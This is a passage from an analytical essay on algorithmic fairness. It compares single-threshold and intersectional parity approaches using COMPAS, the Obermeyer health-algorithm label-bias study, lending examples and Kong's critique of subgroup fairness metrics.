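Every ratio was below 0.8 on both the infra-marginal and the intersectional measures. Putting more emphasis on fairness generally raised the ratios and lowered accuracy. The German Credit results were erratic, probably because the dataset has only 1,000 records.

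For COMPAS, Rahman and colleagues imagined a negotiation. They assumed that public safety advocates would want similar predictions for matched individuals who did reoffend, an infra-marginal measure. Civil rights organisations would want equal average predictions for the two racial groups, an intersectional one. When each side could choose the settings alone, the public safety measure reached 0.83 and the civil rights measure 0.95. These were the results when the two sides shared the weight:

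| Weight on public safety / civil rights | Public safety measure | Civil rights measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

With equal weights, only the civil rights measure improved, rising to 0.92 from no more than 0.64 under ordinary training. The public safety measure ended at 0.70, no better than under ordinary training, so a negotiator for public safety who accepted equal weights would have gained nothing. The method is useful partly because the parties can see these results before they agree.

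The trade-off was better on the medical data. Rahman and colleagues assumed that healthcare providers would favour the infra-marginal measure and public health officials the intersectional one. With equal weights, the measures reached 0.81 and 0.93, both well above their starting points, and accuracy fell by only about 1.5 percentage points.

The COMPAS figures also need caution because 96.6% is a remarkably high accuracy for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years. Islam and colleagues reached only 67% with an ordinary neural network on COMPAS records. The inputs may have included information that revealed whether the person reoffended. If so, a court using only what it knew at the time of the decision could face a much harsher trade-off.

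The weights also do not settle the main disagreements. Rahman and colleagues based the stakeholders' preferences on their reading of the literature and acknowledge that these preferences are hypothetical. Someone must still decide who takes part, how much each party's view counts and how much accuracy to give up. The COMPAS example, for instance, did not include defendants as stakeholders.

Someone must also choose the "fair" features before the bargaining starts. Civil rights organisations might well object to including prior offences, since a defendant's record depends on where police patrol as well as on what he did. Changing the weights would not resolve that objection, because the public safety measure would still match defendants by the same records.

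## When do differences in risk reflect oppression, and who must show it?

Whether it is fair to match defendants by their prior offences depends on why some groups have more offences on record. The main lending example raises the same question, since 23% of group B would default but only 13% of group A. The records may be wrong, as when police arrest a larger share of one group's offenders. If they are accurate, the difference between groups may be the result of injustice or may have other causes.

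| Explanation of the gap | Example | Single-threshold view | Intersectional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | Police catch more of one group's offenders | Correct the score, then apply one threshold | Correct the gap |
| Real risk, unjust causes | Discrimination leaves a group poorer, so more of its members default | Apply one threshold, unless the stakes differ | Make outcomes more equal |
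| Real risk, innocent causes | Older patients fall ill more often | Apply one threshold | Usually accept the gap |

The two views mostly agree about cases where the records are wrong or where groups differ in risk for innocent reasons. Supporters of single thresholds want decisions to follow real risk, so they can object to a score that misstates it. Foulds and Pan advise against parity where groups differ for legitimate reasons. They still think equality has some value whatever the cause of a gap, and ask whether a parent with one toy should give it to the slightly better behaved of two children or have them take turns. But unlike a turn with a toy, a loan can do harm. The two views disagree most about risks that are real but have unjust causes.

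Other writers make the same distinction. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) separates measurement bias from "life's bias", meaning influences on how people's innate potential develops into abilities. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) links correcting measurement errors to formal equality, which means treating like cases alike. It links correcting existing inequalities to substantive equality, which concerns people's actual circumstances.

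A single gap can have all three causes. Of a 10-point gap in default rates, 2 points might come from bad records, 5 from past discrimination and 3 from a difference in age. Yeom and Tschantz's α, the share of a recorded gap that is real, would be 0.8 here, but it would not distinguish the 5 points due to discrimination from the 3 due to age.

### When the records are wrong

Researchers use "label bias" to mean errors in the recorded outcome. Suppose police catch half of all offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, and a court detains anyone with at least a 10% chance of rearrest. The rearrest threshold is the same in both neighbourhoods, but the court detains people in the first if their chance of offending is at least 20%, and people in the second only if it is at least 40%.

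Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". The problem is worse for some outcomes than for others. They cite evidence that US police are substantially more likely to arrest minorities who commit drug crimes than white people who commit the same crimes. For violent crime, the racial make-up of the people arrested is close to that of the offenders victims report, so those arrest records may not be badly biased.

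Errors in the inputs matter less if the outcome is measured accurately. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) notes that COMPAS used prior arrests of defendants and of their friends and family, and that these arrests mean different things in heavily policed communities. A model that includes race could learn from accurate data on reoffending that a past drug arrest is less predictive for Black defendants. If the data on reoffending are also biased, the model cannot reliably learn this.

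The best-known study of label bias, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial tool that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for extra care.

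The tool ignored race and predicted each patient's medical costs. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients had costs of $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were.

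Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better tool would probably produce a smaller increase, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no tool can predict perfectly, and never moved sicker white patients above the cut-off. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% with a model that predicted costs and 26.7% with one that predicted chronic conditions.

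The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of this. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

A parity audit would have missed the problem, because by that measure the tool favoured Black patients. They accounted for about 12% of the records and 17.7% of the patients selected, so the tool selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The researchers found the bias only when they checked whether equally ill patients got equal treatment, which is the single-threshold question applied to the right outcome. A standard check of the data might also have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved cost as a reliable measure, although it is a poor stand-in for need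 where access to care is unequal.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023), a later paper co-written by a leading defender of single thresholds, proves that giving a model more information can make its risk scores worse when the labels are biased. Label bias therefore also undermines the common advice to give a model all the available data.

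Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, he is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests will therefore give him a higher risk score because of his address, when his score should be lower. In general, leaving out a factor improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike, the factor is linked to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other.

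Differences in risk are hard to interpret because nobody observes the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county. The records showed who was rearrested but not who reoffended, so the researchers had to simulate reoffending. Whether neighbourhood data improved or worsened their predictions depended on what they assumed about crime in heavily policed areas.

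They tested the idea on a synthetic copy of the health study's data. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients at every programme size they tried. Supporters of a single threshold therefore cannot simply ask for the score that most accurately predicts the recorded outcome. The same caution applies to risk-adjusted regression, which estimates risk from everything on record.

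### When the risk is real but its causes are unjust

The health data also contain a gap that better records would not remove. Black patients in the study were younger on average than white patients, but they had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients, and 22% had uncomplicated diabetes, compared with 8%. Blood tests showed the same pattern, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

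Some of the causes may lie in the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Because assignment was random, differences between the patients cannot easily explain the result. The trial is therefore good evidence that the relationship between Black patients and the people treating them affects their care, but it does not show how much of the gap in illness results from this.

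Where people live also affects their health. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised housing experiment in which helping people move to a new home improved their physical health. It also describes how redlining channelled Black households into particular neighbourhoods. Together, these suggest one way past discrimination could have led to real differences in health today, although the experiment didn't measure how much of the difference is due to redlining.

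Tang and colleagues found large differences between places within a single demographic group. They analysed about 54,000 breast-screening records from a health system that gives all its regions the same guidelines. White women in poor areas had their first screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in a poor area, matching the rich areas' ages at first screening raised early detections by about 7%, from 1,367 to 1,461. They warn against reading this as proof that structural barriers caused the delay. Women in poor areas may differ in other ways, and the gain comes from a model of cancer, not from observed patients.

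The two sides largely agree about the facts in criminal justice, for example. Foulds and Pan point out that if courts unfairly imprison one group more often, and repeated imprisonment makes people more likely to offend, the group's higher risk results from an unfair process. Corbett-Davies and Goel also acknowledge that detention may lead to crime, but they would still want a court to know the resulting risk.

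These studies make it very plausible that injustice causes some real differences in risk. None estimates how much of the gap between two racial groups is due to injustice, and even such an estimate might not settle whether parity is right. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* considers the view that parity is right when groups have similar potential at birth and injustice has made their abilities differ. It uses one counterexample to argue that unjust causes do not always morally require parity, and another to argue that parity may sometimes be justified without any injustice.

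### Tracing how group membership affects an outcome

Causal models can help analysts separate the causes of a gap between groups. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) uses equations to model how race and gender affect an outcome, both directly and through other factors. It then calculates each person's score as if everyone belonged to the same intersectional subgroup, and ranks people by these adjusted scores.

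Their equations can include an extra term for each pair of attributes. If racism lowers a score by 3 points and sexism lowers it by 2, the equations can use this term to represent Black women losing more than 5 points, as Crenshaw argued could happen.

The adjustment depends on whether an intermediate factor is a fair basis for decisions. Yang and colleagues call such a factor "resolving", and say that accepting one corresponds to the infra-marginality principle. In their invented example, a moving company scores applicants partly on how much they can lift. Being a woman lowers lifting ability by 1 unit, and each unit is worth 0.8 points. Discrimination takes a further 0.12 points from women and 0.08 from Black applicants. These are the points the method would restore, relative to a white man:

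| Applicant | If lifting ability is a fair factor | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.12 | 0.12 + 0.8 = 0.92 |
| Black man | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Black woman | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Lifting ability obviously matters for moving furniture, and Yang and colleagues treat it as fair. (In this example the disadvantages of race and gender simply add up, so it doesn't test the extra term.)

The choice is harder with COMPAS. Yang and colleagues ranked 4,162 defendants from lowest to highest risk score, as a court might when deciding whom to release first. White men made up 25% of the defendants but 33% to 38% of those at the top of the original ranking. The researchers then adjusted the scores in two ways. When they treated prior arrests as a fair factor, the first 500 places included no white men, and when they treated prior arrests as a product of discrimination, all 500 went to Black defendants.

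Results this extreme may indicate a problem with the model. Many defendants have the same COMPAS score, so a small adjustment for race can put every Black defendant ahead of every white defendant with the same score. The model also included only race, gender and prior arrests. If Black defendants in the data were younger on average, the effect of youth on the score would appear as an effect of race.

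Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method rests on strong assumptions that analysts usually cannot test, including that no unrecorded factor affects both arrests and scores. A correct model could estimate how much of a gap runs through prior arrests, but someone would still have to judge whether those arrests reflect crime, biased policing or unjust conditions that led to crime.

### Measuring places as well as people

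Tang and colleagues think researchers should look beyond people's race and sex to the conditions around them, which they call social determinants. A social determinant must meet three requirements. It must describe a shared setting, such as a neighbourhood or school. Social forces such as investment or public policy must largely shape how it varies. And if it is an average over people, the boundaries must not have been drawn according to those people's characteristics. School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies. The postcode itself does not, because it is only a label and, as Tang and colleagues note, a government cannot improve it as it can improve school funding.

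Race and sex alone do not capture the income differences among Black women in different parts of California. Their median income was $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A rule that protected Black women as a single group would treat them all as equally disadvantaged. The figures cannot show that the areas caused the differences, however, since people with low incomes often have to live where housing is cheap.

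Tang and colleagues propose comparing outcomes across levels of deprivation and tracking them as conditions change. This would often require new data. For example, the Adult census dataset, used in several of the experiments described earlier, contains no addresses. Neighbourhood data can be useful in such an audit even when they would make the risk score worse, as with arrests.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, combines better statistical tests with attention to how people are connected. He uses "structural" more broadly than it is used in this dispute, to cover social networks, transport routes and rankings as well as prejudice. One of his tests checks whether a ranking still depends on a protected attribute after accounting for features relevant to the task. This could show that a bank treats applicants with the same income and debts differently,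 but not whether an unjust labour market had lowered those incomes.

All these methods can reduce the uncertainty. A better outcome measure can expose bad records, and experiments can show that particular conditions raise real risk. But institutions often have to decide before anyone has done this work.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Foulds and Pan argue that an organisation in doubt should favour parity. US employment law gives some support, since employers may have to justify a disparity but not its absence. Their main argument, however, is ethical. Wrongly removing a fair gap harms advantaged groups but improves diversity, while wrongly leaving an unjust gap in place harms disadvantaged groups and does not improve diversity. Advantaged groups usually have more resources, so they can bear a loss more easily. Foulds and Pan assume that both mistakes damage merit equally, and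 conclude that correcting the gap minimises expected harm if there is at least a 50% chance that it is unjust.

The argument can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance that the gap is unjust, C the harm of wrongly correcting it and I the harm of wrongly leaving it. Correcting is better when p × I is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (C + I)

The bar is 50% if the two harms are equal, and falls to 40% if leaving an unjust gap does 1.5 times as much harm. Foulds and Pan's premises would therefore justify a bar below the 50% they chose.

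Foulds and Pan attach several conditions to this correction. Organisations should first do their best to find out why a gap exists, using studies of similar settings if their own data aren't enough. They should have good reason to suspect injustice and no reason to suspect a legitimate cause, and the correction should reduce accuracy only slightly. If no loss of accuracy is acceptable, an organisation can instead aim only to avoid widening the gap in the data. If the main harm comes from wrong predictions, it should equalise error rates instead. Foulds and Pan also want organisations to keep monitoring a system after launch. If outside researchers later find a legitimate cause, they would be right to ask for the correction to be changed or withdrawn.

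The assumption of equal damage often fails. In the lending example, parity could mean 300 extra loans to people in group B with a score of 35%. If the scores are right, the bank expects to lose $750 on each loan. If bad records have inflated the scores and the real risk is 15%, refusing these people costs the bank $250 each. Counting only the bank's losses, with C = 750 and I = 250, parity is the better choice only if the chance that the records are wrong exceeds 75%. Harm to applicants should count too. To lower the threshold to 50%, each wrongful refusal would have to do $500 of harm beyond the bank's lost profit.

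A more serious problem is that the argument uses "unjust" for both bad records and unjust causes. If bad records made the risk look higher than it was, most of the extra borrowers would repay. But if discrimination made them more likely to default, the bank would be correcting an unjust gap, as Foulds and Pan recommend, and about 105 of the 300 would still default. The comparison of mistakes leaves out this harm to the disadvantaged group, because it occurs when the organisation has judged the cause correctly. Foulds and Pan's condition about accuracy limits the danger, but a modest fall in overall accuracy can still mean many bad loans to a small group.

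The argument is stronger for jobs and college places, where the people who lose are mostly those who would otherwise have got in. Even there, the losers may not be the people best able to bear the loss. Tang and colleagues prove that under a racial quota, unprotected applicants from a poor area can face a higher standard than protected applicants from a rich area. As an invented example, suppose a college has 250 places and 1,000 applicants, preparation depends only on where applicants grew up, and those from the rich area are twice as likely to clear any given cut-off.

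| Applicants | Number | Admitted with one cut-off | Admitted with racial parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, rich area | 100 | 33% | 40% |
| Minority, poor area | 300 | 17% | 20% |
| Other, rich area | 400 | 33% | 30% |
| Other, poor area | 200 | 17% | 15% |

Racial parity admits 25% of minority applicants and 25% of non-minority applicants. It helps minority applicants from the poor area a little, and those from the rich area more. Non-minority applicants from the poor area had the same disadvantages as their minority neighbours, but their chances of admission fall to 15%.

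Foulds and Pan reply to such worries that results improved for almost every subgroup they examined when they trained systems for differential fairness. That finding covers only subgroups in the data, which may not record class or neighbourhood. A college could adopt a more intersectional rule by adding area to the list of attributes and aiming for 25% in all four rows. This would also reduce the chances of applicants from the rich area, including minority applicants.

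The 50% test also treats a gap as wholly just or wholly unjust. An organisation that thinks injustice explains about half of a gap would often do better to correct half of it. It can also gather evidence while it decides. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it now refuses, absorb the losses and see how many repay. This would test whether its scores are accurate, but not whether the causes of real risk are just.

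Yang and colleagues also put the burden of proof on approaches that minimise intervention, such as those that treat prior arrests as a fair factor. But insisting on parity requires an equally strong assumption, that the groups would have had similar outcomes without injustice. It seems more reasonable to divide the burden according to who can find the evidence. A bank knows how it records defaults, and a hospital can compare its patients' costs with their illnesses, so each should have to show that its measurements are sound. No bank could show that the whole history behind its applicants' incomes was just, so demanding this would amount to requiring parity everywhere. How much doubt should count also depends on the stakes. A website recommending careers can correct a suspicious gap at little risk, whereas a bank or a court needs stronger evidence before doing so.

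### Who owes the correction?

An institution that uses a bad measure should fix it, whatever caused the bias. The hospital may not have caused the unequal access to care that lowered Black patients' costs, but its tool treated those lower costs as a sign that these patients needed less help.

Responsibility for real risks with unjust causes is harder to assign. A bank that had no part in the discrimination can ask why its shareholders or other applicants should pay for it. The government could spread the cost through taxes, and could often address the cause more directly, for example by funding schools or clinics in deprived areas. That would also help people who never apply for a loan, including those outside the protected groups. The government could also pay the bank $750 for each of the 300 extra loans, or $225,000 in total, so that nobody in group A lost a loan. But borrowers who defaulted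 would still need protection, so grants that raised their incomes might do more good.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a 20% chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime does not by itself mean that a court should detain him, since it could offer rehabilitation instead. An institution can thus respond to unjust causes of risk without altering the score or adopting parity.

The case for leaving the correction to society is weaker if society is not making it. When a group is too poor to qualify for loans, the lack of credit may keep it poor, and each bank that applies a sensible threshold contributes to this. Police can create a similar loop by patrolling where past arrests were highest and so recording more crime there. An institution that contributes to such a loop has some reason to act even if it did not start it, and courts and police forces are also part of the government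 that would owe the correction.

The duty is clearest where the institution committed the original wrong. General Motors had refused to hire Black women, so it could not fairly treat their lack of seniority as a misfortune for someone else to put right. A bank that once redlined group B's neighbourhoods would be in much the same position.

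## Does equality between subgroups capture what intersectionality means?

Most participants in the debate over who should correct an unjust gap assume that the intersectional remedy is parity. Several scholars who work from intersectional theory disagree. They think comparing rates across combined groups misreads the theory, and some think institutions should have to do more than equalize rates.

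The philosopher Youjin Kong makes this criticism most systematically in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022). She objects to the view that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as an approval or error rate, is about the same for every combination of protected attributes. Differential fairness and subgroup fairness both fit that description, as does newer work such as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), which defines intersectional groups as all combinations of the chosen attributes.

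### Attributes and oppressions

Kong's first complaint is that researchers combine attributes when they should study how oppressions combine. Her example is the facial analysis software that did worst on darker-skinned women. An engineer might find that the training data contained few pictures of Black women, and add more. Kong asks why there were so few. Crowdworkers often collect the pictures, and some may unthinkingly treat white men as typical humans. Many of these workers are badly paid and risk a ban from the platform if they ignore instructions. The engineers, few of whom are Black women, may not notice what is missing. The shortage can arise without anyone intending harm, and adding pictures to one dataset doesn't change the conditions that produced it.

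This explanation is plausible, but Kong offers it as a possibility and does not trace the history of a particular dataset. Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence gives her firmer support. Poverty, childcare, biased hiring and a lack of services in their own language make it hard for many women of colour to leave violent partners. A shelter could sort these women into finer categories without making it easier for any of them to leave.

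Foulds and colleagues take oppression more seriously than Kong's description suggests, since it is their main reason for wanting parity and one of their five criteria mentions it. But oppression does not appear in their formula, so two hospitals with the same treatment rates have the same ε even if one hospital's gap comes from discrimination and the other's from age. Kong is right that the measure does not distinguish these cases. But Buolamwini and Gebru exposed the problem with facial analysis by comparing subgroups, so her argument is mainly about what should happen after someone finds a disparity.

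### Splitting groups without end

Kong next poses a dilemma. If parity must hold for every combination of attributes, groups keep splitting until each contains one person. If researchers stop earlier, they leave some groups unprotected, which repeats the fairness gerrymandering they wanted to prevent.

Kong considers 30 attributes with two values each, which make more than a billion groups, but in real datasets some groups have very few people even with far fewer attributes. Among subgroups defined by race, sex and age, Himmelreich and colleagues list one with 10 people in the Adult census data, one with 6 in the COMPAS records and one with a single person in a US survey of young people.

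Kong illustrates the dilemma with an imaginary company whose software predicts which applicants will stay at least four years and be promoted. The company has rarely promoted Asian women, and many have left, so the software gives them lower scores. Requiring parity by race and gender would correct this. But the software might also favor Asian men who hold work visas and went to East Coast universities over Asian men who are US citizens and went to West Coast universities. Should the company protect the second group too?

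Suppose that 200 men from each of these groups apply, and the company hires 60 of the visa holders and 20 of the citizens, or 20% of the 400 men. If the company also hires 20% of the applicants in every other combination of race and gender, an audit of those combinations will show perfect parity.

Whether the citizens have a complaint depends on why the gap exists. It could be a coincidence in the careers of a few past employees. Managers could be promoting people from their own universities. Or visa holders might stay for four years because leaving would put their visas at risk. If so, the software is partly rewarding people for being unable to quit, and the company should change its definition of success. The company would not have to hire the two groups at equal rates in any of these cases, but its long failure to promote Asian women is a strong reason to distrust its records about them.

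The example suggests that there can be a good reason to stop splitting groups. Kong is right that any line between relevant and irrelevant groups can be called arbitrary, but that charge can be wrong, and a history of exclusion is a better answer to it than sample size. Her argument works best against researchers who draw the line on statistical grounds, since limits based on sample size tend to drop the people whom oppression has kept out of the data.

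Sometimes the data have no category for a group. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, who describes airport scanners that require the operator to choose "male" or "female". Either choice can set off an alarm, because the scanner compares the traveller's body with a standard male or female shape. If the system records everyone as male or female, an auditor cannot compare false alarms for nonbinary travellers, however much of this data is collected.

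Endlessly splitting groups is also a bigger problem for parity than for a single threshold. If every applicant is a group of one, equal rates mean giving everyone the same chance of a job, as in a lottery. Kong points out that this rule would ignore race and gender, and so would do nothing in particular for women of colour. Supporters of a single threshold want to judge each person on an accurate estimate of their own risk, and finer groups bring them closer to that. Under either approach, though, there is too little data to split groups anywhere near that finely.

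### When equal rates are not enough

Kong argues that parity is not the same as fairness, even in distributing places or loans. She imagines 30 white men and 3 Black women applying to a graduate programme in philosophy. Under parity, a programme that admits one in three applicants from each group would take 10 of the men and 1 of the women. By one 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy PhD in the United States. Kong thinks a programme in such a field may need to admit two or all three of the women to counteract a culture that has discouraged Black women from taking part.

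Differential fairness would count this as a fault. If the programme has 11 places, these are the possibilities:

| Black women admitted | White men admitted | Admission rates | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 10 of 30 | 33% and 33% | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 9 of 30 | 67% and 30% | 0.80 |
| 3 of 3 | 8 of 30 | 100% and 27% | unbounded |

The last row gets the worst possible score because the programme refuses some white men but no Black women. ε does not depend on which group is ahead, so it cannot distinguish the exclusion Kong wants to correct from the remedy she wants.

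Kong does not say how a programme should choose between two places and three. One argument for admitting Black women at a higher rate fits the theory Foulds and colleagues started from. If hostility deters all but the most determined Black women from applying, those who apply may have more potential on average than the white men who apply. This difference would justify unequal admission rates even if the two groups have equal potential in the whole population. A supporter of a single threshold could accept this argument if a good measure of potential confirmed the difference.

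Kong also follows the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that justice concerns domination and oppression before it concerns who gets what. In 2017, US mortgage lenders rejected 18.4% of Black applicants and 8.8% of white applicants. Kong would welcome more equal rates, but says they would leave in place the wealth inequalities and credit-scoring practices behind the gap. Other harms don't involve anything that could be distributed equally. For example, when the scholar Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls", most of the results were pornographic.

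Kong therefore distinguishes weak fairness, which means removing bias from an algorithm after the fact, from strong fairness, which means using algorithms to challenge oppression. She offers questions to guide researchers and leaves each project to develop its own method.

### The reply from the designers of differential fairness

Islam and colleagues respond briefly to Kong. They "broadly agree" that parity may not go far enough, but defend it as "an important starting point toward addressing structural oppression" that suits many applications. They say they tried to build the causes of oppression into their approach. They also believe their definition could be extended beyond parity, but leave that to future work.

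The defence is reasonable but incomplete. Had General Motors kept Black women at the same rate as other workers in 1974, about 117 of the 155 would have stayed instead of one, and few of them would have objected that parity was too little. But the defence does not address the dilemma about splitting groups or how far beyond parity an institution should go. An extended measure would need to record which groups are disadvantaged. Because the argument from equal potential normally supports only equal rates, going further would also need another reason, such as redress for past exclusion or evidence that the applicants from one group are unusually strong.

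### What researchers mean by the word

Kong quotes several papers to show that the view she criticizes is dominant. Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues checked this more widely in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*. They searched Google Scholar for work on intersectionality and machine learning, then reviewed 30 papers from AI conferences, journals and books. They judged each paper against six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge find in intersectional thought, using three or four questions for each theme. A paper needed to address only one question to count.

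| Theme | One of the questions | Papers that addressed the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Do the authors consider combined social categories? | 97% |
| Social justice | Do they aim to end an injustice, beyond documenting it? | 83% |
| Social inequality | Do they discuss how power relations produce inequality? | 83% |
| Relationality | Do they discuss how groups or structures relate to each other? | 60% |
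| Social context | Do they say how their own background affects the work? | 57% |
| Social power | Do they mention power? | 53% |

The pattern supports Kong. Nearly every paper combined categories, but almost half addressed none of the questions about power, even though mentioning power was enough to count. Only 7% of the papers addressed three or more of the questions about relationality. Of the papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of the others, of which there were only eight.

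Ovalle and colleagues object to researchers treating a better fairness score as social justice regardless of what the system does, not to comparing subgroups. For example, they criticize testing fairness methods on reoffending predictions because they think the task itself helps sustain mass imprisonment.

The review has weaknesses. Three people assessed 11 of the papers, but some of the other 19 may have had only one reader. The text also wrongly says that the paper by Foulds and colleagues cites no literature on intersectionality, although one of the review's own tables records that it does. More importantly, the review measures what papers discuss, which is weak evidence of how their systems treat people, because a paper could discuss power at length and still propose a useless method.

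### Turning the criticism into practice

In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) try to give developers more guidance, using a distinction from the scholar Ben Green. Formal fairness judges everyone by the same standard, based on their characteristics at the moment of decision. Substantive fairness also considers the social conditions behind those characteristics and the effects of the decision. Mirsch and colleagues classify all subgroup metrics as formal. Differential fairness fits this category poorly, because its designers proposed it to avoid taking people's present characteristics as given. The single-threshold rule fits Green's description of formal fairness much better.

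Their approach consists of ten desiderata. Some concern the developers, who should question whether their methods are neutral, state how their own social position shapes their work, and write "racism" where they mean racism instead of "bias". Others would affect a system more directly. Here is what five of them could mean for the bank in the lending example:

| What the desideratum asks | What the bank might do |
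|---|---|
| Do not rank forms of oppression | Interview applicants from groups too small for reliable statistics, instead of leaving them out |
| Map who holds power | Find out who chose the data and the goals, and give applicants' representatives a say |
| Consider long-term effects | Check whether borrowers in group B are better off some years later |
| Match the system to its purpose and setting | Withdraw the software if it would make existing injustice worse |
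| Examine privilege as well as disadvantage | Check whether the scores make group A look safer than it is |

One reason to study long-term effects is that an audit of allocation alone can miss them. An evaluation of a labour market programme found that it had allocated its places fairly by the chosen criteria, but unemployment did not improve because the model had underestimated women's risk of staying out of work for a long time.

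In earlier work from the same group, Decker and colleagues proposed replacing protected attributes with personas, which are fictional but detailed people whom developers create with the help of those a system affects. One existing persona, Lea, is an ambitious woman with two children, a husband who works part-time and a dislike of gender stereotypes. A persona can remind developers of circumstances that "woman, 35" leaves out, but it cannot show how often a bank refuses people like Lea. Decker and colleagues had not yet tested the idea, and they acknowledge that personas are expensive and can reproduce stereotypes. Mirsch and colleagues also acknowledge that their desiderata are often complex and costly to apply, and call for feasibility studies.

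Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, found 268 papers mentioning intersectionality at two leading conferences on AI ethics and kept the 63 that took the broader view of it. They extracted 206 recommendations from these papers and grouped them into five themes: working with other disciplines, reflecting on one's own position, sharing control with affected communities, analysing power, and being critical of data and metrics. They then discussed drafts with 27 people at a Dutch research institute to learn what practitioners could use.

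One recommendation is to ask the "zero question", whether AI suits the problem at all. Participants doubted they were free to ask it, and some said that a project's funding can make an AI solution a goal in itself. Others feared blind spots and wanted a checklist before they started. One asked, "There can be so many intersections. How do you check all of them?" This is Kong's dilemma in practice, and the recommendations offer little help with it beyond consulting more people.

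The workshop is useful evidence about obstacles, but not about results. The participants all worked at one institute and volunteered because the subject interested them. Vethman and colleagues also note that they have not yet checked the recommendations against the priorities of activists or people AI systems have harmed.

### Common ground with defenders of single thresholds

Parity has so far represented the intersectional side, but Kong and the scholars who followed her share some of the other side's doubts about it. Both sides say that an institution can equalise rates and still serve people badly, and both want to know how decisions affect people afterwards. Kong asks whether courts should use predictions of reoffending to imprison people or to help them, and Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise suggest rehabilitation as an alternative to detention.

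Kong and supporters of a single threshold disagree about what should replace parity. If the philosophy programme could measure preparation accurately, a supporter of a single threshold would normally admit the 11 best-prepared applicants, whether they included three Black women or none. Kong would allow the programme to favour Black women to change the field. The disagreement is smaller if the programme values diversity, since the longer version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper accepts different thresholds for a college that does. But that paper treats diversity as a goal that a college may choose and weigh against others, while Kong sees challenging oppression as part of what fairness means.

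The conflict is sharper over risk scores. Mirsch and colleagues approve of "affirmative algorithms", such as a pretrial tool that adjusts its output in favour of Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to adjusting scores, and their objection applies even for someone who shares the critics' aims, because a court could openly set a more lenient threshold instead.

### Could a system fail the critics' test?

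A bank can fail a test of parity or of equal thresholds, but it is less clear what would count as failing the critics' standards. Ovalle and colleagues say that their questions are not a checklist, and Mirsch and colleagues say much the same of their desiderata. They have reason to be cautious, because institutions can game a metric or avoid collecting data that might make them look unfair. But institutions can also game a process. A bank could publish a statement about its developers' backgrounds, pay community representatives for their time and still hold Black women to a stricter standard than anyone else.

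Some of the proposals would make good tests if an institution fixed the criteria in advance. The check on privilege is the easiest. If the bank gives a set of group A applicants a 5% risk of default and 9% of a large sample default, its scores understate their risk. Supporters of a single threshold would want to correct that too. The labour programme could have committed to reducing long-term unemployment among women, and compared women who got places with similar women who did not. It could then have failed that test even if it had allocated the places fairly.

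An auditor can also test whether people are able to challenge a decision. Vethman and colleagues begin with a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities unfairly targeted 26,000 families in a search for childcare benefit fraud. People with dual nationality were especially affected. The researchers recommend giving people a safe way to raise concerns. Equal rates of false accusation across groups would not help a family that had no way to appeal, so an auditor could count how many wrongly accused families got a decision reversed and how long it took.

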